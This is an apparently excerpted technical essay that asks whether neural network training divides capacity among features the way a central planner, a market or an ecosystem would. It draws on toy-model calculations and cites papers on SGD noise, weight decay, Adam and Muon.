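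Gradient flow on a fixed loss rules out drive, because no feature's vector moves in a direction that raises the loss. Adam rescales each weight's steps, which weakens the link between usefulness and growth. A weight with a small but steady gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. But apart from momentum carried over from earlier steps, Adam still moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

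A feature might in principle act like the t haplotype's poison by blocking the training signal to a rival. ReLU has a gradient of zero whenever its input is negative. If a feature pushed a rival's neuron below zero on the inputs where the rival would be useful, training would stop maintaining the rival there. Weight decay could then shrink the rival, and the first feature could remove some of the error that the rival used to remove.

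However, the blocking connection would have to come from somewhere. In mice, a random mutation can create a poison, which then spreads with the chromosome that carries it. In a network, the random starting weights might contain such a connection, but training would weaken it wherever a small reduction in its strength lowered the loss. The network could end up in a worse arrangement than the best one without its loss ever rising, as already happens in networks that settle with a feature missing.

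A feature might also gain room by changing the data. In the toy networks, researchers fix how often each feature is active. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own behaviour, a feature could influence which situations come up. Suppose a feature leads a chatbot to steer conversations towards the one subject where that feature is useful. The feature would then be active more often. Frequent features tend to get more room, so this one might take room from skills that users needed more. It would then resemble a driving gene in its effect on the whole but not in how it spreads, because it would still have one copy and no offspring.

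Lindholm and colleagues could measure drive because the same haplotype passed through mothers at the normal rate, which gave them a baseline. To get a baseline for a network, researchers could train two copies from the same starting point on the same examples, but in one copy let the training signal reach the rival's neuron even when ReLU would block it. If the suspected feature grew stronger only in the copy where it could block the signal, and that copy also ended with the higher loss, the feature's growth would have come partly from the harm it did to its rival.

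## Does a single loss function make the allocation central?

Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The loss L therefore changes at the rate

dL/dt = −Σ (∂L/∂w)²

where the sum runs over all the weights w. Squares are never negative, so the loss can only fall, or stand still where every slope is zero. Whatever one feature gains, the change as a whole must lower the loss.

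The earlier contest in one dimension, between features of importance 1 and 0.5, illustrates this. The weaker feature had a head start, rose to a strength of about 0.39 and then faded. Its contribution to the loss doubled from about 0.25 at time 0.5 to 0.5 at the end. The total loss still fell throughout, from 1.40 at the start to 0.95 at time 0.5, 0.67 at time 1 and eventually 0.5.

### Ecosystems can minimise a function too

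A quantity that always falls is weaker evidence of central allocation than it seems. In 1969 the ecologist Robert MacArthur showed that competing species can minimise a single function. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, restate the result for species that eat renewable resources. If the resources recover quickly, each population Nᵢ follows

dNᵢ/dt = −eᵢNᵢ ∂Q/∂Nᵢ

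where eᵢ is a constant for the species and Q depends on all the populations together. As under gradient flow, Q can only fall.

One of their examples has two species and two resources. Q is 3.83 with no consumers and 1.90 once species 2 has settled alone. When species 1 arrives, the density of species 2 drops from 1.47 to 1.15, and Q drops to 1.88. The organisms in the model only eat, breed and die, and none of them benefits from a low Q.

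The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point about physics in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). A falling apple follows the path that minimises a certain integral, but nobody would conclude that the apple deliberately minimises anything. Such descriptions are useful because they predict facts that are hard to see otherwise. For example, if a profit-maximising firm buys more caviar when the price of fertiliser rises, it must also buy more fertiliser when the price of caviar rises.

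The ecological result depends on a similar symmetry. Marsland and colleagues show that a function like Q exists when, for some choice of units of abundance, any two species affect each other's growth equally. The condition fails if, for example, one microbe releases a by-product that feeds another and gets nothing back.

Mehta, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained optimization as ecological dynamics with applications to random quadratic programming*, found a more general correspondence. For any problem of minimising a function subject to upper limits on certain quantities, one can write down an ecosystem, with a species for each limit, whose steady states satisfy the same conditions as the problem's solutions. If one rule caps spending at £10 and another at £12, only the first has any effect, so the species for the second goes extinct. Mehta and colleagues call this competitive exclusion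 between constraints.

The correspondence also covers support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with the widest possible margin. Only the points nearest the boundary determine where it lies. Howell, Cui and colleagues (2019) showed in *Machine Learning as Ecology* that Lotka–Volterra equations can find these points. Each data point is treated as a species, points of the same class compete, points of opposite classes help each other, and the points that determine the boundary survive. Their ecological algorithm, which processes the data one point at a time, distinguished handwritten fours from nines with 98.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 per cent for the standard method. Features are the resources in this model, so the result is not evidence that features resemble species. It does show that the same calculation can be described as optimization or as ecological dynamics.

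A system in which a single quantity always falls cannot cycle or fluctuate chaotically forever. Symmetry is a special case in ecology, and without it populations may never settle. *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems* (Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou, 2026) simulates large communities in which the food a species removes does not exactly match the growth it gains. When the resources were themselves living populations, weakening the match produced chaotic booms and busts. In the simplest case, stability requires the square of the correlation between consumption and growth to exceed the ratio of surviving species to surviving resources. With half as many surviving species as resources, the correlation must be above 0.71. Communities supplied with resources from outside did not become chaotic.

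On a longer timescale, *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models* (Mahadevan and Fisher, 2024) found that any asymmetry in competition for resources led to endless turnover, in which new strains kept replacing old ones and successful invasions never became rarer. Gradient flow on a fixed loss cannot produce either. So a falling loss distinguishes a network from many ecosystems, but not from the ones MacArthur described.

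### Counting the harm to other features

A sharper test is whether the update to a feature takes account of the harm that the feature does to others. The linear toy network makes this easy to check, because its loss is a sum of separate errors. The part that belongs to feature i is

Iᵢ(1 − nᵢ)² + Iᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Suppose that training changed each feature's arrow to reduce only that feature's own part, ignoring its effect on the rest. Repeating the earlier derivation gives Lotka–Volterra equations again, with the same growth rates but a different competition coefficient:

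αᵢⱼ = cos²θᵢⱼ / 2

The coefficient under the total loss was (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)cos²θᵢⱼ / (2Iᵢ), which is this one, cos²θᵢⱼ / 2, plus Iⱼcos²θᵢⱼ / (2Iᵢ). The extra term comes entirely from the harm that feature i does to feature j.

In one dimension both coefficients are now ½, so each feature can grow when the other is at full strength. Both settle at a strength of ⅔, whatever their importances. The table compares the outcomes for importances of 1 and 0.5.

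| | Each feature follows its own error | Both follow the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feature 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Strength of feature 2 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Loss on feature 1 | 0.556 | 0 |
| Loss on feature 2 | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| Total loss | 0.833 | 0.500 |

If feature 1 starts at full strength and feature 2 close to zero, and each follows the gradient of its own error, the total loss rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Feature 2 gains strength even though this makes the network worse, which cannot happen under gradient flow on the total loss. If feature 1 had an importance of 100, the two would still end up equally strong, and the loss would be about 56 instead of 0.5.

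The own-error rule also prevents exclusion in wider layers. Once every arrow has stopped changing under this rule, the squared dot products of any arrow of length 1 with the arrows of the represented features add up to less than 2. A newcomer shrinks only if the sum for its direction is above 2, so it can always grow. In the earlier example in a plane, the three features of importance 1, 1 and 0.9 settle 120 degrees apart, each with a strength of 0.8. Their total loss is 1.04, compared with 0.90 when training minimizes the total loss and the third feature fades. In this model, therefore, a feature disappears only because the updates take into account the error it adds to other features.

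The own-error system nevertheless minimises something. Its updates always reduce

Σᵢ (1 − nᵢ)² + Σᵢ<ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the right-hand sum counts each pair once. When feature 2 invades in the example above, this function falls from 1 to 0.67 while the loss rises. The function contains no importances, since importance now affects only how fast a feature changes. An observer who knew only that some function was falling could not tell this system from ordinary training.

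The same comparison explains why the critical width in Guo and colleagues' simple formula is 265 rather than 133. A rule based only on each feature's own error would keep all 10,000 of their identical features at any width above 133. At a width of 200, representing every feature would give a loss about 7 per cent higher than the best division.

In a language model, most features have no error of their own to follow, because the loss compares only the final prediction with the next word. The loss therefore can't be split by feature as in the toy network, but every weight's gradient still comes from that one loss and so includes the harm to everything else the weight affects. In contrast, generative adversarial networks train two networks on opposing losses, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones, and their training can cycle.

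### A planner and a market

A price can account for harm without a central planner. Suppose each feature had a buyer who paid for every unit of capacity and kept buying until a little more would save less loss than it cost. In the earlier quadratic-network example, five features with importances 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0.2 shared three dimensions. At a price of 4, the buyers would ask for about 3.27 dimensions in total, and at a price of 8, for 2.75. At 5.6 they would ask for exactly 3, in the proportions that minimise the total loss. A planner who knew all the importances could calculate the same division directly.

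Economists once argued about how a whole economy could allocate its resources. According to *Efficient Allocation of Resources* (Koopmans, 1951), Hayek and Robbins held that no central office could do the calculation, and others replied that the managers of state-owned factories could respond to a common list of prices. Koopmans also mentions US Air Force planners who had gone back to collecting the information in one place and calculating a programme from it.

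Koopmans set aside the question of institutions and proved that, in a model of production, every efficient allocation has a set of prices at which no activity makes a profit and every activity in use breaks even. The proof assumes only the technology and efficiency, so the prices are "independent of the notion of a market". The price of capacity in a layer is of this kind. Its existence is evidence that the capacity is divided efficiently, but not of how the network arrived at that division.

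The model excludes increasing returns, which matter in ReLU networks. Below the critical width in Guo and colleagues' formula, a buyer for any one of the identical features would do equally well at the market price by buying 0.0265 of a dimension or none. The price determines how many features the layer can hold, but something else must determine which ones.

Interference is what economists call an externality, a harm to someone who has no say in the decision that causes it. The own-error rule doesn't penalize this harm. When feature 1 is at full strength, increasing feature 2's strength from zero initially reduces feature 2's error by 0.5 per unit of strength and increases feature 1's error by 1 per unit. A penalty equal to the harm would keep feature 2 from growing. Adding such a penalty for every feature would turn the own-error rule into gradient flow on the total loss.

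Gradient descent in practice resembles a planner who publishes prices. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for each weight. The weight's update needs no other information about the rest of the network, just as a factory manager needs only the prices. But there is no bargaining, and features have no money to earn or save. Buyers with more money also have more influence in a market, whereas researchers set the importance of each feature in the toy networks. So the weights are adjusted locally, but a single loss function determines the value of each adjustment.

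### Weight decay as a running cost

The case for central allocation is strongest under gradient flow on a fixed loss, and real training departs from this in several ways. For example, weight decay can make the loss itself rise. In the linear toy network, decay at a rate of 1 shrinks a lone feature of importance 0.2 to zero. If the feature starts at full strength, the loss rises from 0 to 0.2.

The sum of the loss and a penalty on the weights does fall, however. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, shrinking the weights is equivalent to adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss. In the example, this penalty is half the feature's strength, so the sum falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The penalty per unit of strength is the same for every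 feature, so weight decay biases the allocation against features of little use but gives no feature a fitness of its own.

The equivalence fails for Adam. AdamW, a common version of it, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether AdamW minimises any loss with a penalty. For training on the full data set, the paper analyses it as minimising the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) describes AdamW as implicitly minimising a substitute loss that depends on the strength of the decay. On either account, the terms of the allocation change, but by a common rule for all weights.

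### Noise from small batches

Small batches add noise to the gradient, and this noise can determine which of several solutions with equal loss a network reaches. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce its input from noisy examples. In the smallest case the output is a × b × x, and any a and b whose product is 1 are equally good. Gradient flow would stop at the first such pair it reached. SGD kept drifting until a and b were both 1 or both −1, depending on the starting point.

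The reason is that a and b affect how noisy the gradients are. The average squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 for the pair 2 and ½ but only 8 for the pair 1 and 1. To a first approximation, SGD with finite steps follows the loss plus a small extra term:

L + (η/4) × (average squared gradient of a batch)

With a step size of η = 0.01 and one example per batch, the extra term is 0.0425 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. In wider versions of the network, the first layer amplified each input in proportion to the fourth root of the noise variance of the corresponding answer. An input whose answer had 16 times the noise variance was therefore amplified twice as much, although this made no difference to the average loss.

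In that experiment noise determines which of the equally good solutions emerges, but it can also remove something useful. Suppose a weight grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent at each step, with equal chances. It grows by 5 per cent per step on average, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 steps of each kind only about half a per cent of its original value is left.

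*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that SGD can pull whole neurons to zero in this way, even when this increases the training loss. With most common activation functions, a neuron whose weights are all exactly zero stays there. The noise is stronger when the step size is large compared with the batch size.

This is the closest ordinary training comes to giving a feature its own fitness. How long a feature lasts can depend on how noisy its gradients are as well as on how much it reduces the loss, so a useful feature might disappear and leave room for a less useful one. But this is fitness only in the sense of persistence, as with the quartz grains on Bourrat's beach. Noise near zero removes weights, but no feature can use it to take room from another the way a driving gene does.

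Noise can also leave training without any fixed function to minimise. According to *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017), SGD effectively minimises the loss itself only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In the networks measured, the noise was concentrated in about 1 per cent of the directions. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) includes an example with six weights in which noise keeps two of them moving round a circle. They can't be minimising a fixed function, because no such function can decrease all the way round a circle. Features trained by SGD could therefore, in principle, rise and fall in turn, as species do in some ecological models, but the cause would be the noise and not any advantage that the features gained from one another.

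### Optimisers that rescale steps

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. Without noise, Adam still leads to a point where the loss is flat, according to *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026). With noise, it can settle elsewhere. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) studied finding the average of data that take only two values. Plain SGD with steadily shrinking steps converges to the average, while Adam does so only if the two values are equally common.

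An extreme case suggests why. Suppose the data are 1 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.1. If the divisor depended only on the current gradient, every step would be the same size however large the gradient was. There would be nine steps towards 0 for each step towards 1, and the estimate would settle at 0. Adam's divisor also depends on past gradients, which reduces the error, as do larger batches. Data about a sparse feature are lopsided in the same way, since the feature is usually absent. But the theorem is about a much simpler problem than training a network, and it does not show how much capacity sparse features would lose.

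Muon, a newer method, rescales the update to a whole table of weights at once, so that the update is equally strong in every direction it contains. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared Muon with ordinary gradient descent in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In a simple linear network, when one feature is four times as strong in the data as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in about a quarter of the time the weaker one takes. A simplified form of Muon learns both at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker one first, in half the time the stronger one takes.

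They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel and the digit disagreed, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough, the SGD network relied on it more than the Muon network did, and the Muon network did better on images without it.

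The two networks had the same data and loss, so the training method changed which feature was stronger. This biases the allocation, but the gradient that Adam or Muon rescales still comes from the total loss and includes the harm to other features. In the one-dimensional contest, the less important feature would still disappear if both weights took equal small steps in whichever direction reduced the loss.

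### Starting points and changing data

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so the starting weights can matter as much as the loss. In the ReLU version of the one-dimensional contest, they determine whether the weaker feature fades or reaches full strength, and the loss falls throughout training in both cases. A planner who could approve only small reforms, each an improvement on the last, would also end up with different budgets from different starting points. Features don't make copies of themselves that could inherit a good start, so the starting weights bias the result without giving any feature a fitness.

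When the data change, the loss function changes too. Mahadevan and Fisher describe evolution in a changing environment as movement on a "seascape" instead of a fixed landscape. The formula for the competition coefficient shows why old features can then lose room to new ones. If an old feature and a new one are equally important and lie on the same line, the coefficient is 1, so the new feature cannot grow while the old one is at full strength.

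Now suppose the task changes so that errors on the old feature no longer count. The old feature still occurs in the data, but its importance falls to zero. The new feature's coefficient no longer includes the harm to the old one, so it falls to ½ and the new feature grows. Representing the old feature no longer reduces the loss and still interferes with reading the new one, so the old feature shrinks to nothing. The current loss falls throughout, while the loss on the old task rises.

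Updates in this situation ignore harm to a rival feature, as in the own-error system, but only because the current loss gives that rival no weight. The new feature has no fitness of its own, and would stop growing if enough of the old data were returned to the training mix. The allocation is central at each moment, but it does not protect what an earlier loss built. A model that could influence its own training signal would be different, because the standard for which features grow would then depend partly on the features themselves.
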